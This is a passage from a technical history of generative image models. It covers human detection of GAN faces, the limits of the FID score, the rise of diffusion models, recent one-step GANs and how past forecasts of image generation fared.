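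| Generator | Training faces | Images misjudged, no time limit | Exposure needed (ms) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA, 64 pixels | 50.7% | 439 | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA, 64 pixels | 40.3% | 364 | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | CelebA, 64 pixels | 10.0% | about 100 | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA, 64 pixels | 3.8% | about 100 | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | 27.6% | 363 | 13.8 |
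| StyleGAN, no truncation | FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | 19.0% | 241 | 4.4 |

At 64 pixels, viewers did no better than chance at telling StyleGAN's faces from photographs. At 1,024 pixels, they were right 72% of the time when the faces were generated with truncation and 81% of the time without it. About 28% of the truncated faces at this size passed as photographs. The models for the two sizes were trained on different sets of photographs, which may explain part of the gap, but small pictures also leave out the teeth, hair and skin texture in which StyleGAN made many of its mistakes.

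Faces were still easier to generate convincingly than other subjects. Zhou and colleagues also tested BigGAN on five ImageNet classes. With truncation, viewers misjudged about 20% of Samoyed dog images, 7% of French horn images and 2% of baseball player images.

### Faces that seemed more real than photographs

Viewers found StyleGAN2 faces much harder to tell from real ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, reported that 315 paid participants classified its faces and matching photographs with an average accuracy of 48.2%. According to a conference abstract on the same experiment, *Synthetic faces* by Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), the researchers selected 400 generated faces that varied in age, gender and race. For each one, a neural network found the most similar photographs in FFHQ, and the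 researchers picked a match by hand, avoiding complex backgrounds and other people. Participants completed a short tutorial with examples, then judged 128 faces one at a time with no time limit.

Nightingale and Farid trained another 219 people to look for common flaws and told them after each face whether they had been right. Their accuracy was 59.0%.

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, split the data by race and found that the average of 48.2% combined two different results. Participants had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For all other faces, the figures were nearly the same, at 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for real ones.

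They repeated the experiment with the White faces from the same set and 124 new participants, all White US residents. Each person saw 50 generated and 50 real faces of one gender, with no time limit. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, so their overall accuracy was about 43%. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated. The face most often judged computer-generated was a photograph of a real man, and 90% of the participants who saw it made that mistake. People who made more mistakes on the generated faces also tended to be more confident.

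Viewers who saw no difference between real and generated faces would have scored about 50%, so those who scored 43% must have picked up a real difference and interpreted it backwards. Miller and colleagues call this effect hyperrealism. *When fakes feel real*, from October 2026, confirmed it in younger and older adults and found it stronger in the older ones.

To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues asked 610 others to rate the same faces on qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness, without mentioning that some were generated. They rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. The generated faces also looked better proportioned, which viewers took as a sign of a real person. A generator tends to reproduce the most common patterns in its training data. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which may be why only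 its White faces seemed more real than photographs. Truncation could add to the effect, since it moves every face towards the average.

### Exceptional viewers, training and newer generators

Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of face recognition. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this skill helps people tell generated faces from real ones. The researchers used 80 photographs from FFHQ and 80 faces from StyleGAN3. Each picture showed a single person without a hat, glasses or a hand in front of the face. Participants had up to ten seconds for each picture.

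The 63 super-recognisers identified 41% of the generated faces, and 61 ordinary participants identified 31%. Both groups tended to answer "real", which lowers these figures. To remove the effect of this tendency, Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment in which new participants saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick out the generated one. Super-recognisers were right 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Ordinary participants were right 42% of the time, which was reliably worse.

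Training took about five minutes. Participants studied six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and practised on other faces with feedback. Trained super-recognisers identified 64% of the generated faces and chose correctly in 64% of the pairs. For trained ordinary participants the figures were 51% and 48%, so training eliminated hyperrealism in this group but brought them only to about chance. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and Gray and colleagues concluded that super-recognisers rely on cues other than rendering flaws.

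Other attempts at training have also had modest effects. Gray and colleagues cite an experiment by Bray and colleagues, who compared three kinds of training. All three trained groups were about 60% accurate, not reliably better than the 51% of an untrained group.

Gray and colleagues thought their participants did worse than those in earlier studies because StyleGAN3's faces are more realistic than StyleGAN2's. That is doubtful, because Nvidia designed StyleGAN3 to fix how details move, and its still faces had a slightly worse FID. The choice of pictures is at least as likely to explain the difference.

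Most newer image generators are not GANs. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) 96 photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set and asked it to turn each into a new, fictional person with a similar appearance, background and lighting. The generated pictures were cleaner than the photographs, so the researchers adjusted their colour, contrast and blur by hand. Each of 110 participants judged 48 real and 48 generated faces, 500 pixels wide, without a time limit. Accuracy was 43%. Participants correctly identified 58% of the photographs as real, which implies that they identified about 28% of the generated faces as fake.

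The adjustments removed a cue that viewers might have used, although Kramer and colleagues note that nobody would need them just to make a realistic picture. The result comes from one generator, so it may not hold for others.

### What selection does to the success rate

Set side by side, the studies seem to show viewers losing ground with each new generator:

| Study | Generator | How researchers chose the generated faces | Overall accuracy | Generated faces recognised |
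|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN | At random, no truncation | 81% | 82% |
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN | At random, truncated | 72% | 72% |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Varied by age, gender and race; no obvious flaws | 48% | about 45% |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | White faces from the same set | 43% | 34% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | StyleGAN3 | One person, nothing covering the face | 42% (pairs) | 31% |
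| Kramer and colleagues | GPT-4o | Matched to photographs and adjusted by hand | 43% | about 28% |

Much of the drop comes between the second row and the third, where the test conditions changed along with the generator. Zhou and colleagues screened their viewers and chose images at random, while Nightingale and Farid screened the images but not the viewers. Both changes make detection harder, and no study in the table tested StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 under the same conditions, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the change of generator.

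Zhou and colleagues tested the same StyleGAN network with and without truncation, which makes the effect of truncation easier to isolate. Truncation raised the share of misjudged images from 19.0% to 27.6%, and viewers needed about 50% more time to tell the faces from photographs. Truncation also reduces the variety of faces, but viewers who judge one face at a time have little chance to notice this. Truncation made no reliable difference for BigGAN's images of objects.

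Hand selection can matter even more. If only one generated face in ten would survive close inspection, someone who makes 20 and keeps the best has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of ending up with one that does. Miller and colleagues defend the use of screened images because people who use generated faces online also discard the bad ones. Before the 2020 US election, for example, a 17-year-old student took a face from a public website for the profile of an invented congressional candidate, and Twitter verified the account. Screened images are the right test of how easily such a profile can deceive people, but they leave out the generator's failures and so are a poor measure of what it has learned.

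Pictures described as unselected may also have been generated in a way that improved their appearance. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues printed four hand-picked faces and, separately, "uncurated" samples for every dataset. The uncurated samples were random, but truncation moved them halfway toward the average (ψ = 0.5).

Tight cropping makes generated faces harder to detect by removing cluttered backgrounds and other places where generators make mistakes. An aligned face fills most of the frame, and the later studies also used only plain or blurred backgrounds or excluded glasses. But backgrounds don't always reveal that a face is generated. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged generated faces to be human too often, and couldn't tell them from real ones once the researchers removed the backgrounds.

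### Whether FID agreed with people

Researchers rarely ran human tests while developing GANs. They relied on FID, a score that is supposed to be lower for more convincing pictures. Zhou and colleagues compared FID with human error across the six rows of their face results and found a correlation of −0.03, where −1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that FID does not track human judgement well.

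That figure depends heavily on one row, the truncated StyleGAN at 64 pixels, which fooled people most and had by far the worst FID, 131.7. The correlation across the other five is −0.8. The 131.7 is also odd, because by kernel inception distance, a related score, those faces were much closer to real ones than WGAN-GP's (0.005 against 0.046), but by FID they were further away. Five or six results from two datasets are too few to show whether FID predicts how often people are fooled.

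*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* provides much stronger evidence, with 207,000 judgements from over 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators, trained on four datasets. None of the existing scores tested correlated strongly with these judgements. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, people mistook diffusion models' images for real photographs most often, yet GANs often had the better FID. On faces 256 pixels wide, people found GANs and diffusion models equally convincing.

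FID also measures variety, which people looking at single images do not. The researchers found that the diffusion models had not gained realism by giving up variety. The disagreement disappeared when they kept FID's distance formula but replaced its classifier with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, had already traced the problem to that classifier. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so when the classifier processes a portrait, it responds to whatever else resembles one of its 1,000 classes, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a graduation cap. They mapped which parts of StyleGAN2's face images most influenced FID and found that, on average, these lay outside the face.

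FID can therefore be improved without improving the faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues sorted StyleGAN2's output by the classifier's first guess and discarded images until each label was as common as among the real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%. For comparison, the whole style-based design had lowered it by about 16% in 2018. When they measured the same images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the distance fell by less than 1%. The weakness can also affect results by accident. A smaller generator called FastGAN, trained with the help of a network that had learned from ImageNet, reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, although human judges rated its images worse.

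The StyleGAN2 paper shows images from two car generators that, like the two cat generators, had equal FIDs, in this case 3.27. Their precision and recall were also similar, but one produced car-shaped objects more often. Perceptual path length did reflect the difference, at 437 for the better generator and 1,485 for the other.

FID is still useful for measuring large differences, such as the one between ProGAN and WGAN-GP on small faces. But when one good face generator's FID is only a few tenths of a point lower than another's, that is weak evidence that people would notice any improvement.

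### Software detectors

Software could often recognise GAN images that people could not. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) reported that images from the convolutional generators of the time carried "detectable fingerprints", traces that distinguish them from photographs. A classifier trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others with little adaptation.

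"CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now" warned that detection might not last. Detectors still had differences to find because no GAN had reached the perfect match with real images that the 2014 theory describes. If a generator did reach it, no detector could tell its images from real ones. The paper also pointed out that someone who needs only one fake can make several and use one that gets past the detector, just as they can choose the face most likely to fool a human.

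Miller and colleagues showed that the qualities people perceive in faces contain enough information to tell most generated faces from real ones. They gave a standard machine-learning method people's ratings of those qualities in 200 faces, instead of the pictures. It sorted real from generated with 94% accuracy, while the best human participant reached 80%. Participants had noticed useful differences but had drawn the wrong conclusions from some of them.

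Detectors have been less reliable outside the laboratory. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested them on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar photographs and post-processed images. They judged that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real use, a more pessimistic view than the 2019 paper's. Miller and colleagues cite a popular browser extension that works only on StyleGAN faces.

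Evidence on the generators of 2025 and 2026 is limited. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, from April 2026, describes current detection tools as not accurate enough to separate real from generated content. This is background to an experiment on human viewers, and the paper gives no error rates for particular detectors, so it doesn't show how much of their early advantage over people detectors have lost.

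## How diffusion models overtook GANs and what GANs can do now

In early 2021, GANs still had the best scores on most image-generation benchmarks. Two years later, the best-known text-to-image systems, such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, were diffusion models. GANs have since caught up on some benchmarks, and engineers now use discriminators to make diffusion models faster.

### How a diffusion model works

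A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step takes a real photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t sets the mixture, and is close to 1 for a slightly noisy image and close to 0 for one that is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level t, and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared error, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the estimate. Suppose a pixel is 0.8, its noise is −0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network estimates the noise as −0.4, the squared error is 0.01.

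To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly makes small corrections. In one common version, each step estimates the clean image and then adds the estimated noise back at a slightly lower level. In the example, the estimate of the clean pixel is (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.725. If the next level has ᾱ = 0.81, the pixel becomes 0.9 × 0.725 − 0.44 × 0.4 ≈ 0.48.

Training a diffusion model is stable because its target, the noise added to each photograph, doesn't change as the network learns. A GAN's generator trains against a discriminator that changes at every step, which made the two networks circle in the smallest possible GAN. The diffusion loss also covers every training photograph, so a model that ignores some kinds of image has a higher loss.

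The drawback of diffusion models is that the network has to run many times, in small steps, to make each image. Pure noise could have come from almost any photograph, so the estimate with the lowest squared error is an average of them all, which is a blur. When a step removes only a little noise, far fewer results are possible, and their average is a good guide.

Diffusion models date from 2015 but attracted little attention until 2020, when *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel) reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10. The paper described its 256-pixel images of scenes as similar in quality to those of ProGAN, which was almost three years old by then. The model needed hundreds of passes through the network to produce a good image. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) cut this to about 50 and found that results improved predictably with more training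 compute.

### The comparison with BigGAN-deep

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI suggested two reasons why GANs were still ahead of diffusion models on ImageNet. Researchers had spent years refining GANs' network designs, and GANs could give up variety for quality through truncation. Dhariwal and Nichol set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

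"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" borrowed parts of its network from GANs. It used BigGAN's blocks for resizing features, and a layer similar to StyleGAN's adaptive instance normalisation that sets the scale and bias of each feature from the noise level and the class label. Together with more attention layers, the changes lowered the FID at 128 × 128 pixels from 13.21 to 10.21 in a test without classifier guidance, the diffusion counterpart of truncation in GANs.

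That counterpart is classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images, and at every sampling step they moved the image slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for the wanted class. Multiplying this movement by a strength s has the same effect as raising the probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.8 and another 0.4, a strength of 1 favours the first by 2 to 1, and a strength of 10 favours it by 1,024 to 1. Strong guidance therefore makes images more typical and recognisable but less varied. According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), nobody had known how to make this trade with diffusion models before, and simpler methods such as adding less noise during sampling had failed.

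Dhariwal and Nichol recalculated the scores of both kinds of model with the same code:

| Image width | Model | Passes per image | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.02 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 128 | Diffusion | 250 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 128 | Diffusion, guided | 250 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 256 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 256 | Diffusion | 250 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
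| 256 | Diffusion, guided | 250 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 256 | Diffusion, guided | 25 | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 512 | BigGAN-deep | 1 | 8.43 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 512 | Diffusion | 250 | 23.24 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 512 | Diffusion, guided | 250 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model had a clearly worse FID than BigGAN-deep at 256 and 512 pixels. But it beat GANs without guidance on smaller ImageNet images and on single categories. It scored 2.07 against BigGAN-deep's 4.06 at 64 pixels, and 2.57 against StyleGAN2's 3.84 on 256-pixel images of horses. Adding a second diffusion model to enlarge small images improved the FID further, to 3.94 at 256 pixels and 3.85 at 512.

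Guidance might have artificially improved diffusion's FID, since guidance and FID both rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet. In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) checked this by calculating the same distance with an untrained, randomly weighted network. At 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep scored 75.24 and guided diffusion with enlargement scored 11.86, so diffusion's advantage did not depend on measuring with a trained classifier.

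The gain was mainly in variety. Guided diffusion had much higher recall than BigGAN-deep, though lower precision at every image size. Dhariwal and Nichol judged single images from the two models to be of similar quality, but only the diffusion samples included close-ups of ostrich heads, lone flamingos and a tench without a person holding it.

Diffusion models did not need more training compute than GANs to beat them. The 256-pixel model with an FID of 4.59 took 962 days to train on a single V100 processor, against a rough estimate of 128 to 256 days for BigGAN-deep, but a two-stage version reached 4.93 in 126 days. Generating images took longer with diffusion, because the model needed 250 passes per image and BigGAN-deep needed one. The diffusion model still had the better FID with 25 passes, but Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledged that GANs remained faster.

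### Why researchers switched

In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow said that GANs were no longer the state of the art largely because they were harder to train. When he first described the idea in 2014, his fellow students objected that training one network was hard enough without a second network inside the loop. He called this a fair objection in the interview.

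Later attempts to enlarge GANs support him. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) point out in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that diffusion models built from transformers, the networks behind most language models, train with the same settings at every size. But when they enlarged a transformer GAN without changing its settings, training often broke down.

Diffusion models also covered varied data better than GANs, with higher recall on ImageNet. They beat BigGAN-deep on Ravuri and Vinyals's stricter test too, which trains a classifier on generated images and measures how well it recognises real photographs. Coverage mattered more as researchers moved from generating faces to generating images of any subject.

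Text prompts arrived at about the same time, but they explain less of diffusion's success than they seem to. A GAN can take a caption as easily as a diffusion model can, and Bauman notes that artists made the first openly available text-to-image systems by combining GANs with CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. Other GANs had already been trained directly on captions, but on at most about 500,000 captioned pictures, whereas by 2022 diffusion models were training on billions. Text prompts made image generators popular just as diffusion was pulling ahead, so most of the new money and data went to diffusion.

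*GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* argues that researchers abandoned GANs before anyone had tested them at that scale. Gwern, who wrote the essay, asked around for examples of very large GAN runs that had failed, but got none. Brock told him that BigGAN had no successor because his interests had changed, not because of problems with the method. This adds to the essay's case that GAN training becomes more stable as models and datasets grow.

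Two large GANs bear on this argument, one from shortly before the essay and one from after it. In February 2022, Sauer and colleagues presented StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN3's generator trained on ImageNet, where StyleGAN2 had reached a poor FID of 49.20 at 256 pixels. Some engineers had concluded that the style-based design could not handle such varied images, but Sauer and colleagues found that the training method was the larger problem. StyleGAN-XL's discriminators take as input features from two networks already trained to classify photographs, rather than pixels. Adding these features, shrinking the latent code from 512 numbers to 64, and growing the image from 16 pixels upwards were among the changes that lowered the FID to 2.30, against 3.94 for guided diffusion. Recall was 0.53 for both. At 512 pixels, StyleGAN-XL matched the diffusion model's FID after 400 V100-days of training,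 compared with 1,914 for the diffusion model, although StyleGAN-XL's figure leaves out the compute used to train the two pretrained networks.

The FID probably exaggerates this success, as it did FastGAN's, because the discriminators use ImageNet features. StyleGAN-XL also scored better with the untrained network, at 7.06 against 11.86, which suggests that part of the gain was real. No human test shows how large that part was.

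GigaGAN followed in 2023, with 1.0 billion parameters and a training set of billions of captioned pictures from the web. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* reports that simply enlarging StyleGAN2 to 5.7 times its size worsened its FID from 29.91 to 34.07. Adding ordinary attention layers often made training collapse, so the researchers used a version that limits how sharply the output can change, an idea already used to restrain the discriminator. They also had each layer mix its filters according to the caption, and showed the discriminator real pictures with the wrong captions so that it would learn to check whether a picture matched its caption.

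GigaGAN had an FID of 9.09 on a standard set of captioned photographs, better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 (9.62) and DALL·E 2 (10.39) but worse than Google's Imagen (7.27). It made a 512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds and took 4,783 processor-days to train, compared with 2.9 seconds and 6,250 processor-days for Stable Diffusion. But its designers conceded that its pictures looked worse than DALL·E 2's and matched their captions less well, and suggested the good FID might be a quirk of the score. *StyleGAN-T* (2023), another GAN with about a billion parameters, matched diffusion models at 64 pixels but fell well behind at 256.

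Gwern was therefore right that GANs could work at a much larger scale than anyone had tried, and that the lack of large GANs before 2022 was not evidence of failure. He was probably wrong that scale alone cures their instability. GigaGAN became stable only after many fixes, although StyleGAN-T's developers saw no instability when they enlarged their model. Ease of training seems the best single explanation for why diffusion models overtook GANs, because it also explains why so few people tried large GANs. A researcher with one large budget had good reason to choose the method that was less likely to fail.

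### GANs on ImageNet since 2025

The first sign of a return for GANs came in January 2025, when R3GAN, the GAN with a pairwise loss, beat StyleGAN2 on faces (2.75 against 3.78, where lower is better). On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 with one pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Most of the old gap in variety, as measured by recall, had also closed: R3GAN reached 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for BigGAN-deep. Huang and colleagues had not yet tried R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on text prompts.

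GAT, which Hyun, Lee and Heo first released in September 2025, raised the resolution to 256 pixels. It uses an approximation of R3GAN's loss, but both of its networks are transformers, and they work on pictures compressed to a grid of 32 × 32 positions. Hyun and colleagues found two obstacles to making GAT larger. The first was that the early layers of the generator did almost nothing. They therefore made each group of layers produce its own picture and added noise before the discriminator judged it, with the most noise for the earliest layers. Only the broad layout survives heavy noise, so the early layers had to learn it. The second obstacle was that wider networks changed their output more at each training step, which they fixed by setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width.

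With these changes, larger versions consistently had better FIDs, which nobody had shown so systematically for GANs before. The largest reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs (passes through the training set).

In May 2026 the same three researchers questioned an assumption that goes back to ProGAN and its relatives. GANs that produce pictures at several resolutions are supposed to sketch the layout first and refine it later. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, measured how far the small pictures inside such a generator were from the final one. The difference was often more than 80% as large as the final picture itself, and it grew during training. Because the discriminator judged each size separately, one layer could be drawing a plausible dog while a later layer replaced it with a different plausible dog. Their remedy, CAT, adds a cost for the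 difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\,\lVert h_k - h_K\rVert^2$$

Here h_k is the output of stage k, and h_K is the final output. The weights w_k are smaller for the coarse stages because many different pictures share the same rough layout. CAT's FID was 1.56, again after 60 epochs.

The table compares these GANs with other generators on ImageNet at 256 pixels. Flow models are close relatives of diffusion models.

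| Model | Kind | Passes per image | Training epochs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 1 | – | 6.95 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 1 | 480 | 3.45 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | – | 2.30 |
| GAT | GAN | 1 | 60 | 2.18 |
| CAT | GAN | 1 | 60 | 1.56 |
| MeanFlow | Flow | 1 | 240 | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow | Flow | 1 | 800 | 1.72 |
| LightningDiT | Diffusion or flow | 500 | – | 1.35 |
| RAE+DiT | Diffusion or flow | 500 | – | 1.13 |

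CAT led one-pass generators only briefly. The same month, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported an FID of 1.29 for a one-pass model that is not a GAN. In October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reported a still lower FID for another one-pass model, which also beat some multi-step diffusion models. GANs now share their speed, once their clearest advantage, with other kinds of models.

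Small differences between such scores may not be visible. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found clear distortions in images from MeanFlow and its improved version despite their low FIDs.

### Discriminators inside diffusion models

Researchers have also used discriminators to speed up diffusion models. A diffusion model that takes only a few large steps makes blurry pictures, because its squared-error loss rewards an average of the possible images. A discriminator rejects blurry pictures because real photographs are sharp, so training against one pushes the network to produce a single plausible image. The denoising diffusion GAN, an early hybrid from 2021, had an FID of 3.75 on CIFAR-10 with four passes. The 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 passes for an FID of 3.21, according to Huang and colleagues' comparison.

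Most later systems start from a finished diffusion model and train a fast copy of it, a process called distillation. Gwern's bibliography, *‘GAN’ directory*, dates two of the first large ones to 2023: *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, led by Sauer of StyleGAN-XL, and *UFOGen*. Engineers have since combined the discriminator's loss with several other training goals, such as matching the original model's path from noise to image or raising a score that predicts which pictures people prefer.

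*ROAD*, published in October 2026, turns Stable Diffusion XL into a one-step generator in a single stage of training, using only the GAN loss from a discriminator. Its FID of 11.03 was better than every rival's in the comparison, and its scores for caption matching and viewer preference were competitive. On a second diffusion model, it had a better FID than the four-step rivals and the original model, but slightly lower preference scores.

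A similar idea helps one-step generators trained directly to reduce a Fréchet distance, the same kind of measure as FID. A generator can score well on a fixed set of features and still make errors that those features miss. Salimans and colleagues gave a similar warning about training on the Inception Score. *AdvFD* (2026) trains an opponent to find the remaining differences, which improved several one-step ImageNet generators without slowing them down.

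GANs are also good at enlarging pictures. GigaGAN's enlarging network turned 128-pixel images into 1,024-pixel ones in 0.13 seconds with an FID of 1.54, while Stable Diffusion's took 7.75 seconds and scored 9.39.

Most leading text-to-image systems with published methods still generate images in many steps. According to the March 2026 benchmark of one-step models, state-of-the-art systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, need up to dozens of passes through networks with billions of parameters. Goodfellow told Bauman in late 2025 that many image generators still used adversarial training as a component. Neither source establishes which methods the closed commercial generators of late 2026 use.

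### Forecasting a method and forecasting a capability

Someone who predicted in late 2018 that generated images would keep getting better would have been right. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, the best FID fell from about 7 to 3.94 in 2021 and to 1.13 or lower by 2026, and models became able to generate pictures of almost anything a user could describe. But if the same person had also predicted that GANs would make the best images, they would have been wrong by 2021.

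A prediction about a capability is safer than one about a particular method because it comes true if any method works. If three methods each had an independent 40% chance of producing much better images, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Real methods share data, chips and ideas, so their chances are not independent, and the advantage is smaller but still exists. A prediction about a capability also covers methods that the forecaster has never heard of or wouldn't think to include, as few people in 2018 would have included diffusion.

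For the same reason, the weaknesses of the leading method are poor evidence that the capability itself is limited. GANs in 2018 suffered from training collapse and missing variety, but these problems did not hold back image generation, mostly because researchers found a method that avoided them.

Predictions about methods are still useful when the method determines something people care about. The switch to diffusion made each image slower to produce and took away StyleGAN's convenient controls, so a forecast of image quality alone would have been a bad guide to when software could generate pictures instantly. But predictions about methods are harder to score. For example, ROAD trains its generator with only a GAN loss, but the generator starts as a diffusion model, so a forecaster who had bet on GANs could reasonably claim to have been partly right.

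## What researchers expected beforehand and what happened

People often say that GAN image quality kept exceeding researchers' expectations. Testing this requires statements people made before they knew the results. Surprise expressed afterwards is weaker evidence, because people can be surprised by a result without having predicted anything, and they tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they were.

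Most of the surviving predictions are brief remarks in papers, talks and newsletters. Very few have a deadline, and fewer still have a probability.

### The five proposals of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ended the first GAN paper, in June 2014, with five proposals for future work:

1. Give both networks extra information, such as a class label, so that the generator makes the requested kind of image.
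2. Train another network to work backwards from an image to its latent code.
3. Train a family of networks to predict any missing part of the data from the rest.
4. Use what the networks learn to improve classifiers when few labelled examples exist.
5. Speed up training by coordinating the two networks better, or by drawing latent codes from a better distribution.

Researchers built GANs that used labels before the end of 2014. Working backwards from an image to its latent code took two years. *Adversarially Learned Inference (2016)* described a way to train the generator and the backward network together, though Goodfellow noted in December 2016 that nobody had yet demonstrated the idea in its fully general form. By 2017 researchers were using generative networks to fill in missing parts of photographs, a narrower version of the third proposal.

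The fourth proposal worked well by June 2016. Salimans and colleagues turned the discriminator into a classifier with one extra class for generated images, so a dataset with ten kinds of object has eleven classes. Unlabelled photographs are still useful for training, because each must belong to one of the first ten. This gave record results on several datasets with between 20 and 8,000 labels, where classifiers usually needed 50,000 or more. Odena (2016) independently developed the same approach at the same time in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*.

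Progress on the fifth proposal was slower. Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation made training more reliable, but BigGAN's training still collapsed four years later.

The proposals held up well as a list of feasible projects. They can't show whether image quality exceeded expectations, because none mentioned image quality or gave a date.

### Goodfellow's assessment in 2016

In December 2016 Goodfellow gave a tutorial on GANs at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. No existing model was good enough to show what an ideal ImageNet generator would produce, so he used real ImageNet photographs. BigGAN appeared 21 months later.

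In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow wrote that GANs miscounted body parts, drew objects too flat, and failed to coordinate the overall structure of an animal. He thought better network designs could "presumably" fix many of these faults, but he didn't predict how long that would take. He was partly right. Seventeen months later, SAGAN's attention layers improved overall structure, but BigGAN's further gains came largely from scale, and BigGAN still drew crowds and people badly.

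Ian Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial on GANs called the failure of training to converge the largest problem facing them. It also said that generators would presumably grow once researchers solved mode collapse. But generators grew before either problem was solved, and BigGAN was about twice the size of SAGAN. Anyone who had assumed that images couldn't improve until these problems were solved would have expected progress too late.

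Goodfellow's hopes for text did not work out. A GAN's generator learns from the effect of slightly changing its output, which is possible with a pixel's brightness but not with a word. Goodfellow listed three ways around this and thought that success could "unlock the potential of GANs" for language. The language models that now dominate text generation learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, without a discriminator.

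In 2016, Salimans and colleagues also wrote that unstable training and the lack of a proper score had held GANs back, and they hoped for a more rigorous theory. Arjovsky and Bottou supplied part of that theory seven months later, and the FID score followed in 2017, but neither fully solved these problems. OpenAI's June 2016 post *Generative models* was more ambitious, suggesting that such models could eventually learn a dataset's natural features automatically. StyleGAN had largely done this for faces within 30 months, separating pose from colouring without labels.

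### Faces and fake videos in 2017

Karras and colleagues, who designed ProGAN, made the clearest statement about realism. They wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism", and mentioned flaws in fine detail and objects that should be straight but came out curved. They added that "convincing realism may now be within reach", especially for celebrity faces. Their paper came out in October 2017 and they revised it in February 2018, so these remarks preceded StyleGAN by 10 to 14 months.

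Screened viewers could still recognise most of StyleGAN's faces as fake, but ordinary viewers did no better than chance on selected faces from StyleGAN2. That model appeared in December 2019, about two years after the remarks, so convincing faces were within reach, as Karras and colleagues had suggested. It is debatable whether two years counts as "a long way". Their caution was justified for other subjects, since BigGAN's baseball players almost never fooled viewers.

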